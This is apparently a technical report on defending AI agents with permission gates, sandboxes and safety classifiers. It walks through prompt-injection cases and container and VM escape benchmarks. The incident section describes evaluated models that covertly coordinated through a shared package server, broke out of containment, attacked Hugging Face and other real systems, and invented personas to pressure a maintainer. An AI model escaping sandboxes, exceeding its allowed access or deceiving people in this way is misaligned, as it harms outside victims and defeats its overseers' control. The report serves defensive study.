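A gate of this kind can check the arguments of a call but not necessarily where they came from. That is enough if the user keeps a fixed list of addresses. But many people expect an assistant to write to new ones, and if the gate accepts any address, an attacker only has to get the model to fill in the wrong one. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes another runtime with permission checks, lists this among its threats as the "confused deputy", where a model uses a legitimate permission for the wrong person or purpose.

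CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tracks the origin of every argument. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the total to the accountant, whose address is somewhere in the mailbox. The planning model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Without the currency conversion, the program might look like this:

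```
invoices = search_email("invoices this month")
total    = read("Add up the amounts", invoices)
mail     = search_email("accountant")
address  = read("Find the accountant's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, body=total)
```

Here `read` stands for a call to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter, a program that executes other programs, runs the lines in order. It records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it applies a policy to those records, and the policy is also ordinary code.

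Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. Only the reading model sees it. Even if that model follows the instruction, it can only return a wrong value, and no line of the program forwards the mailbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Trusted information alone determines the plan, which fixes the possible tool calls and their order. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it cannot add a branch.

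A stranger might instead pose as the accountant and announce a new address. The program then runs exactly as planned, except that `address` holds the stranger's address. Control-flow integrity is intact, but without a policy the total goes to the stranger. To prevent this, the policy for `send_email` can require every recipient to come from the user's own request or address book. This address is recorded as coming from an email, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

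The policy cannot be equally strict about the message. The total also depends on emails from strangers, so a ban on untrusted data would block every correct total. An attacker can therefore still change the sum by sending a false invoice, which breaks the quality claim but not the data claim.

### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner work one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any data. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. If a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a separate model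 to extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but FIDES then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks any that have serious consequences.

When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

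A rule that mail may go only to permitted readers can be stricter than a user would want. Suppose that each invoice has two permitted readers, the user and the supplier who sent it. If a total combines invoices from two suppliers, only the user may read it, because only the user may read both invoices. The rule would then stop the assistant from sending the total to the accountant, even though the user asked it to.

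Costa and colleagues' other basic rule is that an action with serious consequences must result only from trusted data. Without the rule about readers, this rule lets information reach new people, but only where the user's own request leads there. FIDES can apply it to the choice of tool and the recipient while still allowing untrusted text in the message. It then rejects the false accountant's address, as CaMeL does, because the address came from an email.

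FIDES can also deliberately let a limited amount of untrusted information through. For example, if the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the software can restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can then influence that one bit but cannot pass any text to the planner. This is probably safe for creating a calendar entry, but it would be less safe if the same bit determined whether to pay a bill.

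### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use the AgentDojo benchmark. It has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, and about three dozen goals that attackers pursue by planting instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and a basic planner on it, both with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly, and the completion rates are averages over the four environments.

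| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | on | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | on | 0 | 50% |

No attack succeeds against either planner when the policy is on, so the policy provides the security. FIDES restores some of the usefulness that the policy takes away, but the gain is uneven. The basic planner with policies completed 73 per cent of travel tasks, while FIDES completed 41 per cent with GPT-4o, which often mixed up the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent.

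The zeros somewhat overstate the protection an operator could expect. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator has no list of attacks to work from and must decide in advance which fields a stranger could write to. An attacker can exploit any field that the operator wrongly labels as trusted, because the policy will treat the attacker's content as trusted too.

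CaMeL also sacrifices some usefulness for security, and how much depends heavily on the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it completed 67 per cent of tasks in the original evaluation. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it with smaller models on three of the four environments. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attacks from 58.6 per cent to zero, but task completion fell from 66.7 to 26.3 per cent. Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash were similar. The planner has to write a correct program for data it has not seen, and weak models do this badly.

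CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with a team of agents on each task. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the plan could not change once data arrived. In several cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued anyway. In the same way, the invoice assistant could add up October's invoices and report the total as November's.

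Their security results raise the question of whether strong models still need the protection. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, without CaMeL, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which adaptive attackers beat every leading model tested. The GPT-5.5 result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle other attacks, whereas a rule about where an address may come from also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

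Separating instructions from data also slows the system down. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or reword prompts, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. At the one to two seconds per call they quote for GPT-4, reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the second model with ordinary code when data has a fixed format, and say these changes saved up to half the time in their internal tests.

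### Known gaps

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent reads a database, one sends messages and a third coordinates them. Each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

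The repair is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. In the team version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without policies on the data passed to tools, so the results cover only control-flow integrity, not whether the system would have caught a false address for an accountant.

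Peters-Gill and colleagues report two other gaps, which Garby, Gordon and Sands identified in the interpreter. The first arises when a program skips a branch. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email contains a certain word. If `urgent` stays "no", it reveals that the word is absent, but CaMeL may still label it as trusted. The second arises when CaMeL retries after a policy blocks a program, because the pattern of failures can reveal information about the data that the policy protects.

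Information can also leak through behaviour that no policy covers. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that requests a web page as many times as the value of a secret number. Anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests. The attacker cannot write the program, so this works only if the user's request happens to produce such a loop. FIDES has a similar limit, because its formal guarantee covers data the system copies from one place to another but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls.

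Both designs trust the user's request, so if the user pastes in a paragraph from a web page, the planner treats it as a command. Both also trust tool descriptions. Jin and colleagues list "tool poisoning", in which someone hides instructions in such a description, as a separate threat. A description from an unknown supplier would go straight to CaMeL's planner, bypassing the separation that protects the planner from emails.

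### Four difficulties with policies for agents

Christodorescu and colleagues name four difficulties in applying computer security methods to AI agents. One is that the trusted base includes a probabilistic model. CaMeL and FIDES mostly avoid this for the data claim, because the model can propose a recipient but cannot approve one. But the model can re-enter the trusted base through the policy.

The right permission policy for an agent depends on what the user has just asked it to do, whereas the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions once. If the user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code, it should be able to open that issue and write a comment, but do nothing else there. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permission to write should disappear. The agent could clear its memory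 and start again with a new policy, which is safe but throws away useful context.

Some systems have a model write a policy for each request so that nobody has to do it by hand. *CapLite* (2026) describes Progent, which generates a policy from the user's request, checks each call against it, and updates it after every successful call. A stranger can't influence a policy based on the request alone, though if the model misunderstands the request, the policy will permit the wrong calls. Updates are riskier if they take account of what the tools returned, because text from a stranger could then influence the policy meant to restrict its effects. Fixed policies avoid this risk but need upkeep. In CaMeL each tool has its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

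Another difficulty is that the boundary between a decision and an action is blurred. The gate in the example works because `send_email` has a field for the recipient. Some agents use a web browser as a person would, and a gate in front of the mouse receives only a click at some position on the screen. No sensible policy about private files can be written in terms of click positions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages between the browser and the website, where the action's meaning is recognisable again. It needs help from the website's developers to identify what each message does.

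Still, agents often benefit from following instructions they encounter while working. An agent summarising an issue may find that the issue depends on another and reasonably decide to read both. It also has to follow a tool's manual to use the tool. Costa and colleagues count about 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks as ones where the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read. Some of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES refuses most of those by design.

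Better engineering will remove only part of this loss. A gate resists persuasive text because it checks only where an instruction came from. It therefore cannot tell a helpful instruction in a file from a harmful one unless a trusted party vouches for the file.

### The person who approves

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, most of these systems prompt the user to decide. The user is then another component of the system, who relies on a description of the action and can make the wrong choice.

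The user may recognize an address that is new to the gate, such as the accountant's. But users can also approve the wrong address. The data claim says that no private file goes to an address the user has not approved, so it still holds if the user clicks "yes" on an attacker's address and the attacker gets the file. The claim protects people only if approval means that the user saw the real address, understood what would go there, and had some way to know whether the address was right.

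Software can secure the first two of these better than the third. In Agent libOS, an approval to release sensitive data applies to one exact message, one recipient and one set of sources, and it expires. Zhang also has the runtime check again before it acts, so nobody can swap the file after the user agrees to send it. The user should see the actual arguments rather than the model's summary, which a stranger's email may have influenced. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the text it shows to people, so an instruction planted in a document could reach the user as part of an innocent-looking answer. None of this helps a user who believes the accountant really has moved. It might help if the request also showed that the address came from an email received that morning from an unknown sender.

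Much less is known about how reliably people review such requests. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Tallam and Miller of users who approve warnings without reading them, but neither paper measures how often this happens. Tallam and Miller say that over 30 per cent of users click on harmless-looking phishing links, but they cite a comparison of machine-learning methods for detecting phishing, so the figure deserves little weight. Clicking a link is also a different task from reviewing a request. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse 11 attacks on agents, including two in which a person was the weak link. This shows that attackers target reviewers, but the 11 cases are illustrations, not a sample, so they can't provide an error rate.

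Unless someone has measured how often users catch false requests, an operator should treat user approval much like a learned check. If a user notices 95 per cent of wrong addresses, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of getting one approved. The chance would be lower if the user became more suspicious after catching the first attempt, and higher if the user stopped looking after seeing a thousand legitimate requests for every false one.

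The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers. Reading public or openly shared data needs no confirmation, changes within the user's own files need light confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and anything irreversible or visible to outsiders needs strong approval. Sorting actions into these tiers is difficult. Opening a web page looks like reading, for example, but it can send private data out in the page's address. Agent libOS handles this better because it requires each tool's developer to declare whether the tool takes data in, sends data out or does both.

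### Which claims a gate can carry

A gate can provide most of the support for the data claim, because code can check the recipient's address and where it came from. For this to work, the gate must cover every tool that can send anything, including tools that open web pages, and the operator must label strangers' data correctly. If the address comes from the user's request or address book, the claim depends almost not at all on the model. If users can approve new addresses, the claim also depends partly on their judgment, and nobody has a good estimate of how reliable that is.

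A gate only partly supports the containment claim. It can refuse to run a script or limit which scripts may run, but once a script is running, it can open files and start other programs without making another tool call. Zou and colleagues argue more generally that a tool can pass every check on its arguments and then do something else. The claim therefore depends on restrictions that the operating system or a sandbox enforces while the code runs.

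The gate does little to support the content claim. If the user asks how to make a biological weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and the assistant may not need a tool to produce it. FIDES applies its policies to tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. A gate could also inspect replies, but nobody can yet write the rule it would need as ordinary code. Tracking where the request came from doesn't help either, because these designs trust the user.

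A gate provides very little support for the quality claim. It can stop an action that breaks a rule, but an email that gives the right accountant a wrong total breaks no rule. CaMeL can even make such errors more likely when a program written in advance keeps running on data that a person, or a model free to change its plan, would have questioned.

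## Sandboxes and network limits

Once a script is running, the permission gate no longer controls it, so the sandbox has to. Programs can use a disk or a network only by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. A sandbox restricts what those requests can reach. For the script that adds up the invoices, it can make one folder visible, refuse writes anywhere else and provide no network connection. The limits are the same whether the script is correct, contains a mistake or carries out an instruction planted by a stranger, so the containment claim does not depend on the model's intentions. It does depend on three things, each of which failed somewhere during 2026: the code that enforces the limits, the operator's settings, and the services that those settings leave within reach.

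### How much code each kind of sandbox trusts

On July 1, 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, gave a public talk on sandboxes for AI agents. He compared the main designs by what a program would have to break to escape each one, according to the technology news site The Stack.

| Design | What answers the program's system calls | What an escape has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The host computer's kernel | The host kernel |
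| Container | The host kernel, with a restricted view of the system | The host kernel |
| User-space kernel | A separate program that imitates a kernel | That program, then the host kernel |
| Small virtual machine (microVM) | A guest kernel of its own | The software that runs the virtual machine |

In a container, the host's kernel hides other files, processes and networks from the program, caps its memory and processor time, and can block selected system calls. But a flaw in any part of the kernel that the container can call may expose the whole machine, and the Linux kernel has millions of lines of code. gVisor, a user-space kernel developed at Google, intercepts many system calls before they reach the host's kernel, so an attacker usually has to take over gVisor first.

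A microVM goes further by removing the guest kernel from the trusted computing base for the containment claim, because an agent can take complete control of that kernel and still have no control over the host. The remaining trusted components are the hypervisor, which lets guest machines share the processor and memory, and the programs that imitate a disk and a network card for the guest. Bhardwaj preferred this design, though he did not say it made escape impossible.

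A virtual machine can also block the security software meant to protect a company. When companies asked Anthropic why their security software could not inspect the virtual machine used by one of its products, Anthropic answered that the isolation worked in both directions.

### The same sandbox with a stronger model inside

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measured how well models get out of containers. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built 18 tasks. In each, they put a known weakness into the container or the system around it, and the model had to read a file outside the container. Everything ran inside a virtual machine so that an escape did no harm.

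GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, at about a dollar each. They did best where the weakness was a careless setting, such as a container with administrator rights over its host, and solved none of the tasks in the two hardest of five levels. During development, models found four ways out that the designers had not planned, including default login details in the virtual machine layer.

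Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, it had crashed the sandbox. Some of the improvement came from a larger token budget, since success had risen roughly with the logarithm of the budget, and the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt while the older ones could use only 2.5 million. The weaknesses were planted, so the results do not measure how likely a model is to escape a patched and carefully configured container. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with the container inside it.

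An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how an engineer at the security company told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used. The model first crashed the host by attacking a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. After an update, it escaped through two flaws in a networking library that the engineer's version of Linux had not yet patched. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine from the latest source code with only the necessary features. After about 12 hours, the model escaped again, using three previously unknown flaws and one that the Linux version's updates had not fixed.

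Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes, although the first ended in a crash. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote of the whole approach, "It won't work." The same test suggests a narrower conclusion, that removing exposed code helps. Against Firecracker, a microVM system with much less exposed code, the model crashed the machine but did not escape. One of the flaws it found in the ordinary virtual machine was useless because the engineer had turned off the display. Still, one model's failure in one test is weak evidence that Firecracker is secure, and Trail of Bits thinks the model might have escaped with more time.

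The flaws were there before the model arrived. For Littlewood and Rushby, $p_B$ was the probability that a simple component has any flaw at all. Let $q$ be the probability that a sandbox has a flaw that the program inside can find and exploit in the time available. Then

$$q \le p_B$$

With a weak model, $q$ can be close to zero even if $p_B$ is close to 1. As models become more skilful and get more time, $q$ rises towards $p_B$. A clean record with an earlier model is evidence about $q$ for that model only. An operator who installs a stronger model therefore needs stronger evidence of security, even if the sandbox's code has not changed.

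### Allowlists and what they grant

Many scripts need some network access, for example to download a software library. The usual method is to block all traffic except to hosts on an allowlist. Traffic passes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against the list and forwards or refuses the request. This check is deterministic, like the one on mail addresses.

Network limits protect against some attacks that no training is likely to stop. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had entered the instruction, there was nothing unusual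 for a classifier to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

A proxy can check where a request is going but often not what it will do there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and has to contact Anthropic's servers, so those servers were on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

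If the invoice assistant had done this, the containment claim would have been true as worded, because the code contacted only a host on the list, but the data claim would have been false. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the host offers. The company added a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

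An approved host can also pass data to one that is not approved. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code in isolation. The security startup AIR, which published the flaw in October, found that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate with data hidden in it. When the server checked the certificate, it contacted the attacker's server and passed on the hidden data, so the sandbox never communicated with the attacker directly. According to AIR, Vercel did not yet know how to fix the flaw, and AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

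Suppose sandboxed code can contact only one service, but that service can contact the internet. The code is contained only if the service never relays data between the code and the internet, whatever the code requests. The service and any others it can call are therefore part of the trusted computing base for the containment claim. The operator should also word the claim to cover indirect contact, because a claim that covers only direct contact could remain true while data leaves through the service.

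The risk grows with the number of permitted services. If each of ten services has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the model can exploit to escape the sandbox, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI's August technical report describes how the containment failed.

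Each run had its own container, and separate controls limited the container's network access. Some runs needed to install software packages. To allow this without giving them internet access, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, which could fetch packages from outside and pass them to the containers. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous requests, so containment depended on the infrastructure.

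The first warnings came in May, during training. On May 8 an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them. Four days later an agent that lacked a different file left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board for agents in separate sandboxes. The agents needed no security flaw to do this because their shared credential already let them store files on the server.

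By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining some forbidden access to the internet. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the team did nothing about it.

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The test continued until July 4, when the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in only after that. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory,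 removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted what agents could request. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents regained internet access through another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and later that day they had a new message board. On July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

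From July 11 to 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were by then attacking its internal systems. They had been back on the internet for 11 days. Investigators found the connection with Hugging Face on July 20.

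### The assumption that failed

The claim that test runs could not reach the internet depended almost entirely on Artifactory. On July 9, an agent that had broken out of its container and controlled the surrounding virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got through by using Artifactory.

OpenAI's design assumed that Artifactory would do nothing for the agents except deliver packages. Justifying that assumption would have required evidence that no request from a container could make Artifactory contact another host. This is very hard to show for a large commercial program that routinely fetches things from the internet. Such a program fails Anderson's condition that a critical check be small enough to analyse.

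A second assumption was that runs in separate sandboxes were isolated from each other. But the message board let agents build on each other's discoveries, so thousands of short attempts could add up to one long attack. The test also gave agents a reason to keep looking, because it had 898 tasks and no model had ever solved any of 198 of them (22 per cent), some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

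The repairs before July 7 fixed particular flaws in Artifactory, but the network restriction still depended on it. By then agents had already used Artifactory as a relay and gained administrator control of it, which was strong evidence that it had more flaws. The restriction should have depended on a different component, or on none, as became clear within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI later made that change. On July 20 it began to cut off outgoing traffic from its research containers and required all of them to run in microVMs. It then removed Artifactory from that environment. Under the new design, high-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache of web content. One layer of network controls surrounds the sandbox and an independent layer surrounds the cluster of machines, and workloads should be unable to alter either.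 Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. Such a rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the intrusion if it had been applied to the June 27 alarm.

The new controls did not end the problem. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in late September because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Almost every networked program uses DNS, so it is easy to leave open and forget.

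### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because its machines had internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environment, knew about this access, which resulted from a misunderstanding between them.

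The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Another stopped after it realised that its target was real. A better sandbox with the same wrong setting would not have helped, but a simple connection test before each session would have exposed the mistake.

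Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, keep access keys outside the sandbox and verify the settings before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

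That rehearsal matches the strength of the attack to the model that the sandbox will hold, which a fixed test cannot do. If the model gets out, the testers know the sandbox has a flaw, but if it fails, a flaw may still exist, which is Anderson's objection to tiger teams. The model may not have tried very hard. Marchand and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave up before using its full budget in 92 per cent of its failed attempts.

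AISI intentionally gave models open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*, so that they could download tools and the test would show what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

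In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. GitHub, a public site for sharing code, served the same purpose here as Artifactory had at OpenAI.

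AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, so the 10 runs in 122 do not measure how often sandboxes fail. The figure also cannot be compared with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic counted only runs that gained access to real systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's explanation is more informative than the rate. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved and could do much more under the same settings.

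### Whether better isolation would have been enough

Some critics thought OpenAI's problem had an ordinary engineering solution. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the package server was unnecessary. He said agents could instead ask a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

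He also suspected that nobody had been monitoring the environment. OpenAI's August report contradicts this, since alarms went off on June 27 and July 5. The failure was in how people responded to the first one.

Keirstead is probably right about isolation in the ExploitGym case. The outbound controls stopped an agent that already controlled its virtual machine, and without Artifactory the agent would have needed a flaw in those controls or another service to misuse. A read-only package store would also have removed the message board. Isolation slows the work and makes the test less realistic, but these drawbacks seem small when developers are testing a model because they do not know how well it can attack.

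Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants in everyday use could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. Green sees both parts of a computer worm here, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, although Green knows of no case outside tests.

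A data diode would not work for these assistants, because people use them to send and receive messages. The AISI incident supports Green's concern, since the agents did their damage through a connection that AISI had chosen to give them. Better isolation can make it much harder for a program to reach things that are off limits, but it does not restrict how an agent uses the access it is allowed.

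The operator of the invoice assistant can still keep the two apart. The script only has to add and convert numbers, so it needs no network access. A separate tool, subject to the permission gate, can fetch the exchange rates and put them in the script's folder. The sandbox's allowlist is then empty, and the trusted computing base for the containment claim consists only of the microVM software, the parts of the host kernel and hardware that it uses, the settings, and the program that copies files in and out. The copying program needs as much care as the rest, because a file the script leaves behind can do harm if something outside the sandbox later runs it.

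## Safety classifiers around a model

Neither the permission gate nor the sandbox can support the content claim, because a harmful answer can be plain text. The system has to check the meaning of that text before the user receives it.

A short program can't tell dangerous requests and answers from harmless ones. A list of forbidden words would block a nurse who asks how to treat ricin poisoning, but not a request that calls the poison "the extract". Adding words to the list would catch more disguised requests but also block more legitimate questions. Whether an answer would really help someone do harm also depends on how accurate and complete it is, which a list of words can't measure. Developers therefore use safety classifiers, which are often language models smaller than the one they guard.

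### The pipeline and its thresholds

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI and AISI, treat the usual arrangement as a wrapper around a model. Let $q$ be the request and $m(q)$ the model's answer. An input classifier gives the request a score $f_{\text{in}}(q)$ between 0 and 1, and an output classifier gives the answer a score $f_{\text{out}}(m(q))$. Each score has a threshold, $t_{\text{in}}$ or $t_{\text{out}}$. The user receives the answer only if

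$$f_{\text{in}}(q) < t_{\text{in}} \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{out}}(m(q)) < t_{\text{out}}$$

and otherwise receives a refusal. An attacker starts with a harmful request $q_0$ and rewrites it as some $q$ that passes both tests. The attack succeeds only if the result is a harmful answer to $q_0$, so a disguise that leads the model to answer some other, harmless question gains the attacker nothing.

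The thresholds determine how much harm the system misses and how many people it wrongly refuses. Suppose that out of a million requests, 100 seek help with a weapon, and that an input classifier performs as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches four more harmful requests but also refuses 19,000 more harmless ones. At 0.1, only about one refusal in 200 is correct. An operator might accept that rate for biological weapons but probably not for bad language.

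A second classifier can catch more harmful requests while adding few refusals of harmless ones. Suppose the output classifier also misses 5 per cent of harmful cases and refuses 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Together, the two classifiers refuse at most 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. They miss 0.25 per cent of harmful requests if their errors are independent, but still 5 per cent if they miss the same ones, which is a real possibility when the classifiers have similar training.

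Against an attacker who keeps rewording a refused request, the threshold mostly determines how long the search takes.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented safety classifiers are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifiers should permit and block. The chemical version permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of example requests and answers for each category. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. They can cover a new danger by extending the list and training again.

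After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues wanted above all to prevent universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so occasional successes help much less than reliable ones. If an attacker has a 0.6 probability of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. They offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration, and it would be less reassuring if the attacker could ask again or were a chemist who needed help with just one step.

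In the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful person got six answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, counting all of that person's reports together.

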